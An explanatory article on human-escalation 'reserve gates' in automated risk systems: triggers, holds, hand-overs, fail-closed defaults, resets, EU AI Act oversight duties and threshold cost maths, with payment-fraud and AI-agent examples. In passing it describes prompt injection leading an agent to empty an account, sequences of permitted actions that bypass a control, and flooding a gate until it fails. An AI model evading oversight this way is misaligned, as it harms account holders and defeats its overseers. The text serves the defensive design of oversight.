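# Human-escalation thresholds as reserve safeguards in automated risk systems

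## What a reserve gate is, and what it means to change an output

An automated risk system scores a stream of cases, such as payments, loan applications or commands that a software agent is about to run, and acts on nearly all of them without asking anyone. Some of these systems contain a reserve gate, a check that leaves ordinary outputs unchanged and stops the system or calls a person only when a case crosses an extreme threshold. For example, a rule that halts a bank's outgoing payments when the totals look impossible may not act for years. A working gate, such as a spam filter, fires often enough to change results on ordinary data.

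The idea comes from industrial protection systems, which act only when a dangerous condition appears. Electropedia's *protection system* (2014), from the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) online vocabulary, defines the nuclear version as a system that monitors a reactor and, when it senses an abnormal condition, automatically starts actions to prevent an unsafe one. Operators can also trigger it by hand. In a pressurised-water reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, and a trip cuts power to the electromagnets so that the rods fall.

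According to IEC text that the automation manufacturer Omron reproduces in *What Is A Mode Of Operation?*, a safety function in "demand mode" has no influence on the equipment until a demand arises. Anti-lock brakes and chemical plant protection systems work this way. In "continuous mode", the safety function controls the equipment all the time, as burner control does in a furnace. A reserve gate is a demand-mode function. A working gate resembles a continuous-mode function more loosely because it still acts case by case, but both affect ordinary operation.

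*DeXposure-Claw* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between components of an AI system. The system forecasts credit exposures in decentralised finance (lending and trading services that run as programs on blockchains) and drafts recommendations for a human supervisor. The paper calls a component "load-bearing" if removing it changes results on ordinary data, and "safety-reserve" if its effect appears only in a crisis or when the data degrade.

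### An ordinary case and an extreme one

In a hypothetical example, a payments firm runs a monitor that scores 10,000 cases a day from 0 to 100, where each case is a payment instruction. One case in a million is extreme, meaning that a thief has hijacked an account and is about to empty it, so an extreme case arrives once every 100 days on average. The firm sets the threshold, the score at which the gate fires, at 95.

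An ordinary payment scores 12. The gate does nothing, the system releases the money within a second, and no person ever sees the case.

An extreme payment scores 97. The gate fires and the system places a hold, which keeps the money in the account. While the gate holds, the account is in safe mode, a restricted state in which the system may watch the account but may not pay from it. The system then escalates the case, which means passing it to a person with authority to decide it. A duty officer reads the file, telephones the customer, and ends the hold by either refusing the payment or releasing it.

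In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a paper on guards for AI agents, each action *a* gets a risk score *s(a)* between 0 and 100. The guard allows the action automatically if *s(a)* < θ, where θ is the threshold, and otherwise escalates it.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software around language models, describes three ways to involve people in an agent's work. Some systems pause for approval before every potentially consequential action, and others act first and then show the results to a reviewer. Both involve people in ordinary cases. The third way, an escalation trigger, lets the agent run until a specific risk signal appears, such as an irreversible operation or confidence below some level. Whether such a trigger is a reserve gate depends as much on the cases the agent handles as on the code. If an agent regularly deletes files, it will regularly set off an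 "irreversible operation" trigger, which makes that trigger a working gate.

Most of the vocabulary distinguishes whether a gate fires from whether it should. A demand is an occasion when the gate should fire, whether or not it does. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, point out that IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard, never formally defines "demand", and they read it as a predefined state or event that requires a response. A miss is a demand on which the gate does not fire, such as when the thief's payment scores 80, or when it scores 97 but the command to place the hold fails. A false trigger is a firing without a demand, such as when an honest customer buys a house, the payment scores 96, and the gate holds it.

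Two rates describe how often these errors happen. Sensitivity is the share of demands on which the gate fires, so a gate that catches nine in ten hijacked payments has a sensitivity of 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary cases on which it fires. Ordinary cases are far more common than demands, so false alarms may outnumber correct flags even when this rate seems low, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns. At a rate of one in 10,000, the payments firm would see about a hundred false triggers for each real demand.

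Protection engineers also measure the two errors separately. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, list the average probability of failure on demand alongside the spurious trip rate. The match with a scoring system is imperfect because probability of failure on demand concerns equipment that cannot perform its function, whereas a working monitor can still miss a demand by giving the case too low a score.

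The invented example is also simpler than a real case because the reader knows which payment is extreme. *Oversight Has a Capacity* treats the correct label for an action as a distribution over reviewers, since reviewers disagree about what needs stopping. A real firm may learn only weeks later that a payment was theft, or never learn it. Counting demands therefore takes some judgement. The payments gate also faces between three and four demands a year, which is frequent by industrial standards. IEC 61511 classes a safety function as low-demand if demands come no more than once a year.

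### Four things a gate can change

Suppose the officer examines the payment that scored 97, concludes that the customer really sent it, and releases it, as the automated system would have done. Did the gate change anything?

The gate did not change the decision, but it delayed the payment by forty minutes. It also made a named officer answerable for approving a payment that would otherwise have gone out on the software's judgement alone. The record now includes a score, a hold, a name and perhaps a reason. An evaluation that compares only final decisions would miss the changes in timing, accountability and the record.

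A forty-minute delay gives the officer time to telephone, but it may also make the customer miss a deadline. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that a gate with no exception can become unsafe when delay does the greater harm. It also holds that an escalation must connect each flag to a named decision owner and to the state it pauses. An officer who receives only a score must either redo the monitor's work or accept the score unchecked.

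Of the changes a gate makes, designers most readily count answerability as a benefit. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a "legal interlock", a component that issues the escalation and, on approval, executes exactly the approved act. It records each approval against a named person, so that even a reflexive approval is attributable. Attribution doesn't improve the quality of the approval, which the proposal explicitly leaves outside its architecture. A gate can also make someone responsible without giving that person the means to exercise the responsibility. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that people placed in automated systems often rubber-stamp, and that observers tend to blame them for accidents even when the designers set them up to fail. Boeing at first blamed the pilots for the 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, but investigators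 then found that the automated flight-control system had a design flaw and that training materials gave pilots too little information about it.

A gate can change the record without changing the output. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes a release check for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, in which each metric has one of three modes. A failed "observe" metric appears in the report but generally does not influence the decision. A failed "review" metric sends the item to a person, and a failed "block" metric stops it. Operators can run a whole gate in observe mode by disabling its actions and keeping a shadow log of when it would have fired.

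A reserve gate must pass the output unchanged when a case scores below the threshold, and must change the system's state otherwise. Let *f(x)* be the automated output for case *x*, *s(x)* its score, and θ the threshold. If *s(x)* < θ, the system emits *f(x)*. If *s(x)* ≥ θ, it withholds *f(x)* until a person returns a decision *h(x)*, which may equal *f(x)*.

The norm concerns the state of the system, so an officer who confirms a payment does not violate it. A gate violates it by slightly lowering every ordinary score, or by only logging a score of 97 and letting the payment through. *AGO AI Quality Gate* guards against the second failure with a fixed list of critical checks, including checks for leaked secrets and personal data, that block release even if somebody has mistakenly set one of them to "observe".

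Both halves of the norm face reasonable objections. If officers confirm every case that reaches them, the hold may add little besides delay and paperwork. A case just under the threshold gets no attention, although it may be nearly as dangerous as one just over it. How much weight these objections deserve depends on how gates and reviewers behave in practice.

### Blocking an action and forcing a look

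The payments gate stops something the system would have let pass, while other gates stop the system from doing something drastic. Suppose the firm's software can also freeze a customer's account without human approval. A gate could hold the freeze whenever the evidence for it looks poor and send the case to the officer instead.

Shu and colleagues built blocking gates. A language model drafts tickets at four levels of severity: Monitor, Investigate, Recommend-Reduce and Contingency. Before release, the system computes a data-health score between 0 and 1 by averaging four checks, such as data freshness and completeness. If the score falls below 0.7, the system enters safe mode and issues only Monitor or Investigate tickets. A separate gate blocks Recommend-Reduce and Contingency tickets whenever average confidence in the alerts is under 0.6. The audit log stores the state of both gates with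 every ticket.

A reactor protection system is closer to the payments gate because it interrupts a process that would otherwise have continued. But it goes further and shuts the process down before anyone has checked it.

Blocking gates and attention-forcing gates fail in opposite ways. If a blocking gate doesn't trigger when it should, the system does too much, such as freezing an innocent customer's account because of stale data. If it triggers when it shouldn't, the system does too little, and a thief keeps withdrawing money while a justified freeze waits for approval. When an attention-forcing gate misses, the system does too little and a hijacked payment goes through, while a false trigger makes it do too much by stopping a legitimate payment.

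"Make the gate more cautious" is therefore an ambiguous instruction. If the firm makes both gates easier to set off, it will freeze fewer accounts automatically and stop more payments. *Oversight Has a Capacity* calls a miss catastrophic and a false alarm an annoyance, which is fair for an agent about to run a dangerous command but much less clearly so for a gate that can delay an emergency measure.

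### Three readings of a gate that never fires

If the payments gate has not fired in a year, there may have been no demand. The threshold may also be too high, so that hijacked payments with scores of 80 or 90 went through. Or the gate may be broken and would not have placed a hold at any score. The log of firings is empty in all three cases, so it cannot distinguish between them.

If extreme cases make up one in a million and arrive independently, the chance of seeing none in 100 days is about 37%, and the chance of seeing none in a year is under 3%. It is therefore unremarkable for the gate to stay silent for a quarter, but a full year of silence suggests a problem with the threshold or a fault. These estimates depend entirely on the one-in-a-million rate, which is stipulated for the firm in the example. A real operator would have to estimate it from very few events.

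For a blocking gate, "no demand" can also mean that the system never proposed anything drastic. Shu and colleagues tested a language model that worked from raw market snapshots, without forecasts. It recommended no high-severity actions in 29 weeks, so a blocking gate would have had nothing to block. The false-intervention rate is the share of the targets of high-severity actions that turned out not to need them. In this case it is zero divided by zero, and the researchers warn that such a result is "not a safety guarantee".

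Their tests also include a clear instance of a badly placed threshold. In one, they hid 80% of the network's links and of the data describing its members, which is surely an occasion for a data-health gate to fire. The average health score fell only to 0.751. With the threshold at 0.70 the gate stayed silent in every week, and the system went on to recommend severe actions with a false-intervention rate of 0.40. With the threshold at 0.85 it entered safe mode every week and recommended none. (This gate fires when a score drops, so a threshold that is too hard to reach is a number that is too low.)

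A broken gate is hard to notice because an idle device can fail without consequences. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009), a reprint of the 2003 edition of IEC 61511-1, includes this in its definition of demand mode, in which a dangerous failure of the safety function creates a potential hazard only if the process or its ordinary control system also fails. The standard uses proof tests to reveal undetected faults so that someone can repair them. Where a human action is part of the safety system, it also requires the performance calculation to include that person's availability and reliability, so an officer who does not answer the telephone is also a fault in the gate.

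The payments firm could run a proof test by planting a fake payment instruction designed to score 97, then checking that the system holds it and the officer responds. If either step fails, the gate is broken. But because the planted case is designed to exceed the threshold, a successful test can't show whether a year without holds means that there were few risky payments or that the threshold is too high. To find out, someone has to trace what happened to the money from the highest-scoring payments the system released.

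## How the gate is built: trigger, hold, hand-over and default

A reserve gate has five parts: a trigger that sets when it fires, a hold that restrains the system, a hand-over that sends the case to a person, a default for when nobody answers or the gate is down, and a reset that ends the hold. A fault in one part can make the others useless. The payments firm could correctly score and hold every hijacked payment and still lose the money because the duty officer is asleep and the software releases unanswered payments after an hour.

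### The trigger

The payments gate triggers on a severity score, which estimates how much harm a case could do. This works when the designers know what a disaster looks like, but it typically fails when a dangerous case resembles an ordinary one. For example, a thief who sends fifty payments of €1,000 may never score above 20.

A confidence trigger fires when the model's confidence in its answer is low, but it misses any mistake the model makes consistently.

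A data-quality trigger fires when the inputs look too poor to support a decision. It can fail to fire if the measure of quality is poor, as happened when Shu and colleagues hid most of their network.

A novelty trigger fires when a case is unlike anything in the model's training data. *6G* (Soldani, Nahi and colleagues, 2026) proposes mobile networks run partly by AI agents. It points out that designers can use familiar cases to set how often the trigger fires on such cases, but can't guarantee how many truly novel cases it will miss, because nobody has a representative sample of those.

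A fixed rule triggers when the action itself has a certain property, such as being impossible to undo. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends such rules for exact violations, because asking a model to infer what a rule can establish only adds variance. But a rule that examines one action at a time can miss a sequence of permitted actions that together bypass a control. The book suggests having another AI agent examine the whole sequence, though it acknowledges that nobody has independently measured this division of labour.

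### When the trigger shares the model's mistakes

If the model that approves payments also produces the severity score, one misreading can cause errors in both. For example, when a thief copies a customer's habits, the model may classify the payment as ordinary, approve it and score it 12. That score is too low to trigger the gate, even though the firm built the gate for such cases.

Let *m* be the probability that the acting model mishandles an extreme case, and *n* the probability that the trigger misses it. If the two errors are independent, both happen with probability *mn*. If the errors have correlation ρ, the probability is

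*mn* + ρ√(*m*(1 − *m*)*n*(1 − *n*)).

If *m* and *n* are both 10%, the joint failure rate is 1% when the errors are independent, 5.5% when ρ is 0.5, and 10% when ρ is 1. So a trigger with a 10% miss rate can cut undetected failures by a factor of ten or not at all, depending on ρ.

An independent signal comes from different evidence. A phone company's record that the customer's number moved to a new SIM card yesterday would help the payments firm even if the payment looked normal. Running the same model again on the same payment would help much less.

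In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) put the trigger inside the acting model. Before each consequential action, their agent consults rules for the whole organisation, the workflow, the agent's own role and the current situation. It then proceeds, corrects its plan or escalates. They argue from organisational psychology that people follow rules they have internalised more reliably than rules imposed on them. An agent also has the full context of its task, so it might catch a breach that no external rule covers.

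Bandara and colleagues concede that a language model doesn't internalise rules as people do and can give different answers to the same question. It is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. An injection that gets an agent to empty an account could also get it to conclude that no rule forbids this. An internal check may be a useful addition, but it's a poor choice as the only reserve gate.

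Human reviewers are one candidate for an independent signal. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) argues that AI systems tend to fail together in novel, adversarial or ambiguous conditions, while human failures don't correlate with those of the AI. The paper takes this claim from earlier literature and doesn't measure it. It adds that pairing people with AI doesn't automatically restore resilience. An officer who sees only the model's summary of a payment may well repeat the model's mistake.

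### A screening chain that reaches a clinician last

*Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Karnam and Joshi, 2026) describes a chain of three language-model agents, called Worker, Risk and Legal, with a confidence trigger at every stage. Each agent screens text for self-harm risk and labels it "safe", "unsafe" or "escalate". A "safe" or "unsafe" label ends the screening, while "escalate" passes the text to the next agent. The text goes to a clinician only if all three agents return "escalate".

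The clinician therefore receives the uncertain cases, which aren't necessarily the severe ones. If the first agent is confident that a message is unsafe, the chain commits that label without consulting anyone. Requiring three escalations in a row also reduces the number of referrals. If each agent escalated 30% of what it received, under 3% of all messages would reach the clinician.

To measure its uncertainty, each agent queries the language model repeatedly and estimates how often the model returns each label. It discards a label once the highest plausible estimate for that label falls below the lowest plausible estimate for the leading label. If only one label remains, the agent returns it. If the agent reaches its query limit first, it escalates.

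Karnam and Joshi tested the chain on 161 chatbot responses from AEGIS 2.0, a safety benchmark, and 250 Reddit posts from SWMH, a mental-health dataset. They compared several query budgets with both a single agent making one query and a chain in which each agent takes a majority vote of three. The error rates below exclude escalated items.

| Setting | AEGIS: escalated | AEGIS: safe labelled unsafe | AEGIS: unsafe labelled safe | SWMH: escalated | SWMH: safe labelled unsafe | SWMH: unsafe labelled safe |
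|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 2.5% | 15.9% | 28.3% | 0.8% | 23.7% | 10.0% |
| Chain, majority of three | 1.9% | 11.4% | 29.0% | 0.4% | 23.1% | 10.0% |
| Chain, budget 50 | 100% | – | – | 100% | – | – |
| Chain, budget 75 | 4.4% | 10.0% | 29.8% | 2.4% | 22.7% | 10.0% |
| Chain, budget 100 | 3.7% | 9.5% | 28.3% | 0.8% | 22.7% | 10.0% |

Karnam and Joshi report as their main result a 40% cut in false positives on AEGIS, from 15.9% with a single agent to 9.5% with a budget of 100. These rates correspond to 7 errors among 44 safe items and 4 among 42, a difference of three items, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. The improvement also takes 80 to 90 queries per item instead of one.

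The false negatives matter more for a reserve gate. With a budget of 100, the chain sent six AEGIS items to human review and labelled 32 unsafe items safe. Extra queries didn't help, because every setting missed the same items. Repeated sampling can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, because it only detects variation in the model's answers.

Karnam and Joshi attribute much of this to bad labels. Some AEGIS items labelled unsafe were appropriate refusals by a chatbot, so the true miss rate is probably below 28%. In the Reddit data, where every post from a suicide forum is labelled unsafe, all the working settings missed the same five posts out of 50. Two of the writers explicitly denied suicidal intent, one was a caregiver asking how to help somebody else, and two expressed distress indirectly, which a clinician might have recognised. All three agents use the same clinical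 scale for suicide risk, so the later agents offer little protection against a gap in that scale, even when a message reaches them.

The jump to 100% escalation at a budget of 50 follows from the stopping rule. After *T* queries for each of the three labels, the margin of error around each estimate is

*w* = √(ln(12*T*²/δ) / 2*T*),

where δ is the permitted probability of error. If every answer agrees, the leading label has an estimate of 1 and its rivals have 0, so the agent can discard the rivals only when *w* is below 0.5. A budget of 50 allows about 16 queries per label. If δ is 5%, *w* is then 0.59, and the agent must escalate even after unanimous answers. It needs at least 24 queries per label, or 72 in all, which is why a budget of 75 works.

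An operator who cut the budget from 75 to 50 to save money would therefore send every message to a clinician, and wouldn't save money, because all three agents would use their full budgets on every message. On AEGIS, the budget of 50 used more tokens (the units of text a model processes) than any other setting.

### A specification for a mobile network

Soldani and colleagues, who work at the Japanese operator Rakuten Mobile, combine several triggers in one gate. In their proposal, AI agents diagnose faults and change network settings through approved tools. A high-impact change must first pass a test in a digital twin, which is a simulated copy of the network that software keeps synchronised with the real one. A faster prediction model screens routine changes, but only under these conditions:

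| What the gate checks | Condition for the fast route |
|---|---|
| Reach and reversibility | The change stays within one administrative domain, has an automatic way to undo it, and leaves enough margin on every affected performance measure |
| Match with the live network | Topology and inventory match exactly, and performance figures differ by less than a set bound |
| Age of the data | The data are newer than a set limit |
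| Prediction period | The prediction covers the time that the effect takes to settle, and goes no further ahead than engineers have verified its accuracy |
| Confidence | The whole 99% prediction interval lies within safe limits |
| Track record | Over the last 10,000 gated actions, prediction errors number no more than twice the expected 100 |
| Novelty | The novelty score stays below a threshold based on familiar cases |

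The gate checks the age of the data separately because a twin that matched the network at the last comparison may no longer match it. A change that fails a condition goes to the twin or to a person.

The specification is precise about what to measure, but operators would have to set many of the values when they install the system. The researchers report no test of the gate and don't establish how often it would fire. If *q* is the share of changes that the fast route can't accept at all, and *p′* is the share of the remainder that fails a later condition, the share needing fuller checks is *q* + *p′*(1 − *q*). If *q* were 20% and *p′* were 10%, 28% of changes would need fuller checks, making it a working gate. Nobody has measured either number, so it's too early to call the design a reserve gate.

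### The hold

When a trigger fires, the system can block the action until somebody decides, delay it for a fixed time, switch to safe mode, or act at once and notify a person.

Blocking is the strongest choice, but it works only if the action can't proceed without passing through the block. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, which can record a rejection while leaving the action possible. For example, the payments officer might click "refuse" in a case-management tool, but the payment could still go out if the payment software works from a different queue.

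A delay gives the officer time to object, and the payment goes out if nobody does. This suits cases where most flagged payments are honest. But the facts can change during the wait. If the officer approves a payment at 10:40 based on the balance at 10:00, the approval may no longer make sense. Soldani and colleagues address this by having the system read the network's state again just before it commits a change.

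If the component that carries the agents' commands fails, the design's safe mode stops new agent actions while the network's established functions continue under their own controls. The typical failure is half-finished work, because disabling an agent doesn't undo what it has already changed across the network. The system must therefore sort out operations in progress before it retries anything.

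Acting and notifying makes sense when delay is harmful and the action is easy to reverse. A temporary freeze on an account qualifies because the officer can lift it, but a transfer to a foreign bank doesn't, because the money may be gone by the time the officer reads the notification.

### The hand-over

The reviewer needs to know what the system proposes to do, why the gate fired, what the evidence is and how much time remains. For the hijacked payment, the officer might receive a message stating that the system is about to send €48,000 to a new payee, and that the score is 97 because the login came from an unfamiliar device and the payment would empty the account. The message would include the login records and state that the payment must leave by 17:00 or wait until the next day.

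*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds the verdicts the reviewer can give and the event that restarts the system. Without these, the reviewer's decision may have no effect, or the account may stay on hold indefinitely.

The evidence should give the officer a practical way to discover when the system is wrong. For example, the officer can call the customer on a phone number recorded before the suspicious login, since a thief who controls the account may have changed the number. A fluent explanation of the score doesn't provide such a check. In five experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that people checked an AI's output more when checking took less effort.

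Systems can easily lose the reason for an escalation. In the self-harm chain, "escalate" may mean that an agent ran out of queries or that the model repeatedly chose "escalate". Karnam and Joshi acknowledge that the chain treats the two cases alike, so the clinician can't tell indecision from a consistent request for specialist review.

The reviewer also needs the authority to refuse the action, release it, or ask for more time. If the duty officer can't refuse a payment over €25,000 without a manager's approval, the gate should call the manager.

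### When nobody answers or the gate is down

A gate fails closed if it blocks the proposed action when it can't obtain a decision, and fails open if it lets the action go ahead. Which is safer depends on the action. If the payments gate fails closed, the money stays in the account, but if a gate on account freezes fails closed, the account isn't frozen and the thief can still use it.

Soldani and colleagues make fail-closed the general rule. If any component of the gate is unavailable, the system denies the action and records the cause as an outage rather than a considered rejection. Requests for human review wait in a queue, and the system denies any that are not answered within a time limit. This prevents anyone from pushing an action through by crashing the gate or waiting for the reviewers to go home, but it also means that an outage or an empty office stops actions that the network needs.

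The drawback becomes dangerous during an attack. Suppose an intruder takes over a server and an agent proposes isolating it from the network. If the intruder floods the gate with requests until it stops responding, a strict fail-closed rule blocks the isolation and the intruder keeps the server.

The 6G design therefore exempts three kinds of containment: slowing traffic, quarantining equipment and revoking credentials. The operator must authorise these actions in advance and test them in the digital twin. They remain available while the gate is down, but the system limits how often they can run, makes them expire, and logs each use as a top-priority incident. Without these limits, an attacker who could trigger quarantines might use them to take the network down.

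The same trade-off applies to the payments firm's gate on account freezes. Let *r* be the probability that a thief controls the account, *L* the loss per minute if so, *t* the expected wait for an officer in minutes, and *C* the cost of freezing an honest customer's account for that time. Freezing at once is better on average if

*rLt* > (1 − *r*)*C*.

If a thief can take €500 a minute, the officer needs 40 minutes, and a mistaken freeze costs €1,000, the firm should freeze at once whenever *r* exceeds about 5%. The argument for acting first depends heavily on the freeze being temporary, because *C* would be far larger if the firm closed the account permanently. It also relies on an estimate of *r* from software whose accuracy may be in doubt, so there is good reason to restrict the exception to actions that people can reverse.

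Staff may also need to bypass a gate in an emergency. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that they record who was responsible, the reason, the scope of the exception, the evidence available at the time, and the follow-up required. It warns that without a lasting record, a gate becomes optional whenever pressure rises.

### The reset

For a single payment, the officer's decision ends the hold. An account or a whole system needs a reset rule, because its risk score keeps changing. Suppose an account enters safe mode at a score of 95 and leaves as soon as the score falls below 95. Scores of 94, 96, 93, 97, 92 and 96 would then trigger the gate three times. The officer would be called three times about one problem, and the thief could make payments during the two gaps between holds.

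The usual remedy is to set separate entry and exit thresholds, which engineers call hysteresis. The account enters safe mode when the score reaches 95 and leaves only when it falls to 85. Between those values, the account stays in its current state. With the same six scores, the gate fires once and continues to hold. For a data-health score, where low values are bad, the exit threshold is higher than the entry threshold, so a system might enter safe mode below 0.70 and leave above 0.80.

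A wide gap between the thresholds prevents flickering, but it also prolongs safe mode after the danger has passed. If the account's score depends on its recent payments, and safe mode prevents payments, the score may never fall because there are no new payments to lower it. The firm then needs another way to end safe mode, such as a review by the officer after a fixed time.

Some gates should stay shut until a person reopens them, even if the score looks good. This makes sense when the hold has interrupted work that somebody must repair. Soldani and colleagues note that restoring a network after a failure requires saved copies of its earlier state, a named owner for the rollback, and a correct order for restarting components that depend on each other. Their table gives conditions for escalating an action but no separate exit thresholds, so an operator building the gate would have to add them.

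### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them during use (European Commission, official text as of 27 July 2026). These systems include software for assessing people's creditworthiness.

Paragraph 4 requires that overseers be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor its operation, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Under the remaining items, which SafeguardsAI's *EU AI Act Implementation Guide* reproduces, they must also be able to interpret the output correctly, decide in any particular situation to disregard, override or reverse it, and interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

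These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The requirements for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 14 covers the overseer's abilities in much more detail than when the system must call the overseer. It sets no score threshold, no maximum response time, and no default for an unanswered escalation. Agent Liability EU, a commentary on the Act, likewise notes that the law specifies no minimum level of oversight. The phrase "safe state" also leaves the designer to work out whether stopping is safe, which is hard when delay causes the harm.

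A reserve gate on its own may not satisfy the article. If the officer sees only cases that score 95 or more, nobody can override the system's decision on a case that scores 80. A provider could reasonably give overseers access to every case and use the gate to direct their attention.

The Act leaves no room for a reserve gate in systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Under Article 14(5), in the copy that the German data-protection firm DATUREX publishes, an organisation may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, however high the system's confidence. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. For other high-risk systems, Article 14 contains no basis for choosing between a threshold of 95 and one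 of 60.

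## Where the threshold should lie

The payments firm can choose between a threshold of 95 and one of 60 by comparing the cost of a review with the loss it averts. Let *p* be the probability that a payment is theft, *L* the loss if the money goes, *a* the probability that a review averts that loss, and *c* the cost of the review. Releasing the payment unreviewed costs *pL* on average, while reviewing it costs *c* + *p*(1 − *a*)*L*. The firm should therefore escalate if

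*paL* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/(*aL*).

Suppose a review costs €50, a theft costs €100,000, and officers stop 80% of the thefts they review. The threshold is then a theft probability of 50/80,000, or 1 in 1,600, so an officer should review even a payment that is 99.9% likely to be legitimate. If the probability of theft is 10%, a €50 review prevents an average loss of €8,000. A gate that escalates only when the probability of theft reaches 95% would release that payment, so its threshold is far too high.

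The firm has to work out from past cases what share of payments at each score were theft, because a score of 95 doesn't mean a 95% probability. If that share reaches 1 in 1,600 at a score of 60, the threshold should be 60. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a similar rule for AI agents that make yes-or-no decisions, assuming that review removes the error entirely. With the same costs, the agent should escalate whenever its confidence is below 99.95%. The proof requires accurate probabilities. At this threshold, an agent that overstates its confidence by a tenth of a percentage point could act at three times the intended risk of error.

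The threshold is very different when errors cost little relative to human review. In *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, a review costs about 64% as much as a misclassification. If reviewers are always right, a post should go to them only when the model is more than 64% likely to be wrong.

The loss also varies from case to case. For a €500 payment, the threshold probability is 12.5%, so the firm should compare *paL* with *c* for each payment rather than use one probability for all payments. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) likewise recommends ranking cases by the chance of error, the impact, the cost of review and whether a reviewer can do anything about the problem. When the budget covered review of 20% of cases, this ranking and a ranking by risk alone led to nearly the same exposure to wrong answers. The fuller ranking did better on a second measure, but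 that result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which errors reviewers can fix.

If a reviewer can't do anything to prevent the harm, *a* is zero and no probability of harm justifies a review. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, calculate an AI agent's expected harm as probability times severity times reach. They prove that only prevention works against irreversible harm, but they assume that review can't intercept the irreversible act. The payments gate avoids this problem by holding the money before the officer looks at the case.

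The cost rule minimises average cost, which may be the wrong aim for a firm that one theft could bankrupt. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, argue that averages hide rare, severe losses because most of an agent's actions cost almost nothing. Their system samples possible results of the agent's next action and gives the costliest ones the most weight. It then compares the weighted cost with a budget for the whole task, so a risky early step leaves less of the budget for later steps.

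### Chow's reject option

The cost rule is related to the reject option in pattern recognition, which C. K. Chow of IBM analysed in a 1970 paper reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Under Chow's rule, a machine that reads printed pages, for example, withholds its decision if even the most probable reading isn't probable enough, and the item goes to a rescan or manual inspection. For a given error rate, no other rule rejects fewer items. Chow also pointed out that the machine would have read some of the rejected items correctly, so preventing one error usually means rejecting more than one item.

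A reserve gate sends people the cases that could do great harm, but Chow's rule sends only those a machine can't classify. With two classes and equally costly errors, the machine rejects a case only if its probability lies between *c* and 1 − *c*, where *c* is now the cost of rejection as a fraction of the cost of an error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of *c* = 0.2. At that setting, a machine would classify a payment with a 97% probability of theft as theft, and one with a 1% probability as honest, without human review, though the payments firm should send both to the officer.

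The rules differ less when errors have unequal costs. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a general form in which the machine rejects a case if the expected loss from its own output is at least the cost of rejection. If a review costs €50 and a missed theft costs €100,000, the threshold is a 1 in 2,000 probability of theft. It rises to 1 in 1,600 if officers miss a fifth of thefts.

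Chow's rule is optimal only when the exact probabilities are known, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes as impossible in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) summarises research by Fumera and colleagues, who found that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are significantly wrong and proposed separate thresholds for different classes.

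### The pull of the base rate

The rarer theft is, the smaller the share of alarms that are genuine. If π is the share of payments that are theft, *r* the gate's sensitivity and *f* its false-positive rate, that share is

π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

With 10,000 payments a day, one theft per million payments and 90% sensitivity, the gate catches about 3.3 thefts a year. The number of false triggers depends on *f*:

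| False-positive rate | False triggers a year | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 700 | about 5,200 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 365 | 0.9% |
| 1 in a million | about 4 | 47% |

Reviewing alarms is worth the cost on average, although an officer who finds one theft in every 112 alarms might reasonably ask for a higher threshold. That rate, 0.9%, is about 14 times the break-even probability of 1 in 1,600, and each €50 review averts about €710 in losses on average. The false-positive rate would have to rise to about 1 in 700 before the gate merely broke even on average.

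Raising the threshold usually lowers sensitivity as well. If moving from the middle row to the bottom row cut sensitivity from 90% to 50%, the firm would save about €18,000 a year on reviews and lose about €117,000 more to theft.

The threshold can be too low even when these averages look acceptable, because the highest-scoring alarms may account for nearly all the thefts. The firm should check the payments just above the threshold and raise it if fewer than 1 in 1,600 of them are thefts.

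The cost of a false trigger also includes the harm to the customer. If the average hold costs an honest customer €200, the total cost is €250 and the threshold rises to about 1 in 320. The threshold would be higher still for a gate that can delay a hospital's emergency payment.

### When reviewers run out of time

The share of cases a gate escalates is π*r* + (1 − π)*f*. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) defines the same quantities for a system that escalates to a larger language model instead of a person. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 700, the payments officer would receive about 14 cases a day. If the officer has time for only five, reviewing one case means leaving another unreviewed.

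The firm can account for this by adding a charge λ to the cost of each escalation, so that it escalates only if

*paL* > *c* + λ.

λ should equal the net benefit of having the officer review the case that the new one displaces. If that is €350, the threshold rises from 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 200. In practice, the firm could raise λ until the officer can handle the expected number of escalations each day. If λ stays high for months, hiring a second officer would probably be cheaper.

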